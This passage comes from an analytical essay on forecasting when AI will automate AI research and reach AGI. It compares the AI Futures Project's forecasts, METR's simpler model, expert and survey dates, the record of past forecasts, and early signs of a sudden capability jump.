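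Kokotajlo was struck that his forecasts from time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, and he became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the main inputs for all three methods. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced the choices.

The model allows for faster growth as AI takes over research, but not for a one-off discovery of the kind Byrnes expects. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, made his forecast less certain to account for such possibilities. The model gave him a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%. He was concerned about unknown obstacles and about a rumoured overhang in the initial training of models that might make 2026 unusually fast.

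### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa thought that the AI Futures Model was too complicated and too sensitive to assumptions about time horizons. One of its 33 inputs controls whether doublings get easier or harder, and changing that input alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents his alternative, which has eight inputs and doesn't use time horizons:

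$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \sigma\big(v\,(\log CS - \log E)\big)$$

*S* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is human labour and *C* is computing power. The share of research tasks that AI can do is *f*, which reaches half when *C* × *S* equals *E*. As *f* rises, people concentrate on the remaining tasks. If AI can do 90% of tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ control how much labour and computing power matter, and β controls how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

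The last input, *v*, controls how quickly better AI leads to more automation. Kwa assumed that efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, for a combined 13-fold a year. At that constant pace, going from 50% automation to 99% would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years, depending on which of the values of *v* he considered is used. In the full model, automation speeds up research, while growth in computing power slows after 2029. Its median date for 99% automation is 2032.

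Kwa deliberately made the model cautious by assuming that AI never automates the last task, that good performance on one task can't make up for poor performance on another, and that time horizons don't grow faster than exponentially. The model also has no separate role for research taste, the judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth trying. Even so, Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

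Even a large jump in efficiency would change this forecast only modestly. Suppose a new method made AI software 16 times as efficient overnight, which is more than twice Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the transformer. At 13-fold growth a year, that gain equals about 13 months of growth. The jump would matter much more if it also let AI do tasks that greater efficiency alone never could, but the formula for *f* doesn't allow for such tasks.

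The news from Anthropic challenges this model. Kwa assumed that AI could do a quarter to a half of AI research tasks in January 2026, an uplift of 1.3 to 2 times. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers may have needed an uplift of about 10 times by the autumn, which would mean AI doing 90% of tasks. At January's pace, the model would take at least 15 months to get from 50% to 90%, rather than the nine months between January and the autumn. Either AI is helping less than Cotra thinks, or the model's forecast of progress is too slow.

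### The forecasts after November 2026

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week of METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the report to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by a substantial amount.

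They used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| What the method extends | Date |
|---|---|
| Recent progress in research taste, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| How much each new ECI point adds to the speed-up | July or December 2027 |
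| The AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last date gets later if the simulations must also match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May, because most simulations that fit November alone were growing faster than that.

These dates are close together partly because most of the methods rely on METR's report, Anthropic's own figures or both. METR was very uncertain about its estimate. If AI's contribution turns out to be nearer 1.2, the earliest forecast will lose most of its support.

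The February date also depends on a questionable assumption about judgement. In a typical simulation that matches the 1.7-fold speed-up, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the poor judgement models showed in Epoch AI's tests. However, the August update from the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

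Cotra doesn't think current trends rule out even faster progress. If the acceleration at Anthropic causes further acceleration, Cotra finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Two founders of Google DeepMind give slightly later dates, for different milestones. Shane Legg uses "minimal AGI" for an AI that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. On 25 November 2026, Digg reported that he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Demis Hassabis sets a higher standard for AGI, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. The Free Press Journal reported in October that he expected AGI within two to three years.

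Surveys of AI researchers give much later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reports that the latest large survey, from 2023, had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, down from 2060 a year earlier. The median for automating all human labour was 2116. Since a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, some of that 69-year gap probably comes from how long respondents expect businesses to take to adopt it. The wording of the questions can also change the answers by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

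| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Better than top experts at virtually everything | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Legg | Typical human cognitive abilities | Over 50% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
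| METR, Kwa's model | 99% of AI research automated | 2032 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Better than people at every task | 2047 |

Only the last two forecasts predate most of the 2026 results. Kwa's model could be updated with a faster starting pace, and the survey is more than three years old, so neither is good evidence that experts now disagree with the earlier dates.

### How good have past forecasts been?

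Cotra made her predictions on 14 January 2026, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. At the long-run pace, the longest horizon would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent progress had been faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

METR's February estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was already about 12 hours. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November result of about a working week is near the top of her original range and well below her new guess. She may have corrected too far, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then.

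The ECI was easier to predict. In January the record was 154 and the index was rising by 15.5 points a year, which pointed to about 169 in December. The actual record is 174, and two or three of the extra points probably come from changes to the scale. A forecaster who extended the trend would have been only a few months behind, even in a year with a model like Mythos Preview.

Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Some other forecasters thought this was too high, but in February she still considered it about right. With less than a month left, full automation looks very unlikely, though one result can't show whether 10% was a bad estimate.

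The AI Futures Project has graded its own *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised this to about 75%, and by August the group's estimate was 70% to 90%. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario may therefore have been too fast about most things but too slow about AI's contribution to research, which drives its later events.

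The group's latest surprise was a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, gave this less than a 4% chance. A result that unlikely is a reason to doubt the model and to check the measurement. The group is still looking for the model's mistake and hasn't reached strong conclusions.

Individual forecasts have moved both later and earlier, so there is no consistent trend that we could correct for by expecting even earlier dates. Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. The group's forecasts then moved earlier in 2026, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

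Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has few resolved forecasts to learn from. Most predictions are for events that haven't happened, and people define those events differently. One prediction that will resolve soon is Anthropic's, which was for powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6%. A failure would count against Anthropic's prediction but would be little evidence for or against forecasts for the end of 2027.

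### Signs of a coming jump

The most useful early sign of a jump would be a growing gap between general capability and lasting learning. If the ECI keeps rising while agents remain bad at applying old lessons to new jobs, an overhang is growing, and a better learning method could produce a large jump. If capability and learning improve together, a jump becomes less likely. The gap could be visible years before a jump, but it would indicate the jump's size, not its date. To track the gap, researchers would need to run tests like Continual Learning Bench on every major model, which nobody seems to be doing consistently.

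Measuring learning efficiency would give better information about timing. One of Alexander's readers argued that an agent that learned 100 times more slowly than a person would be useless, because someone would have to show it a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of 5 or 10. If the number of demonstrations needed fell tenfold every year, the agent would match people in two years, but most users would notice only the last few months of progress. Researchers who counted demonstrations from the start would have up to two years' warning of what seemed to users like a jump.

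A completely new method could cause a jump if its advantage over existing methods grows as models get bigger. Developers could check for this by testing both at several small sizes and comparing how quickly they improve with scale. The warning period would run from those tests to the first big training run. If developers had to wait for the industry's computing power to grow, at a rate of fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase in scale would take more than three years. A company that already had the chips might need only a few months, and outsiders would get no warning unless it published the tests.

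Sarma and colleagues consider AI's effect on AI research the most relevant sign of rapid gains and possible discontinuities. They suggest that people with longer timelines should reconsider if AI automates more than half of AI research, or if agents can complete several-week software projects on their own. At the current doubling time, agents would go from one-week tasks to three-week tasks in about six months. But AI would also pass both thresholds through steady growth, so passing them is better evidence that powerful AI is near than that a jump is coming.

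To tell the two apart, researchers would have to check whether the pace keeps rising, as it would in a runaway loop. This sign might not give much warning. The AI Futures Project's dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher range from 3 to 20 months after METR's report, and a public report can be months out of date when it appears. Cotra notes that Anthropic has at least said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

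The last sign is a new model that scores far above the trend. This sign takes time to interpret. For example, two months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the first successor that made its lead look like a one-off. The sign comes too late to warn of the jump, but it can warn of what follows. In the worked example, a jump in the first two years comes on average 13 months before AI reaches the target, while a later jump gives no advance warning.
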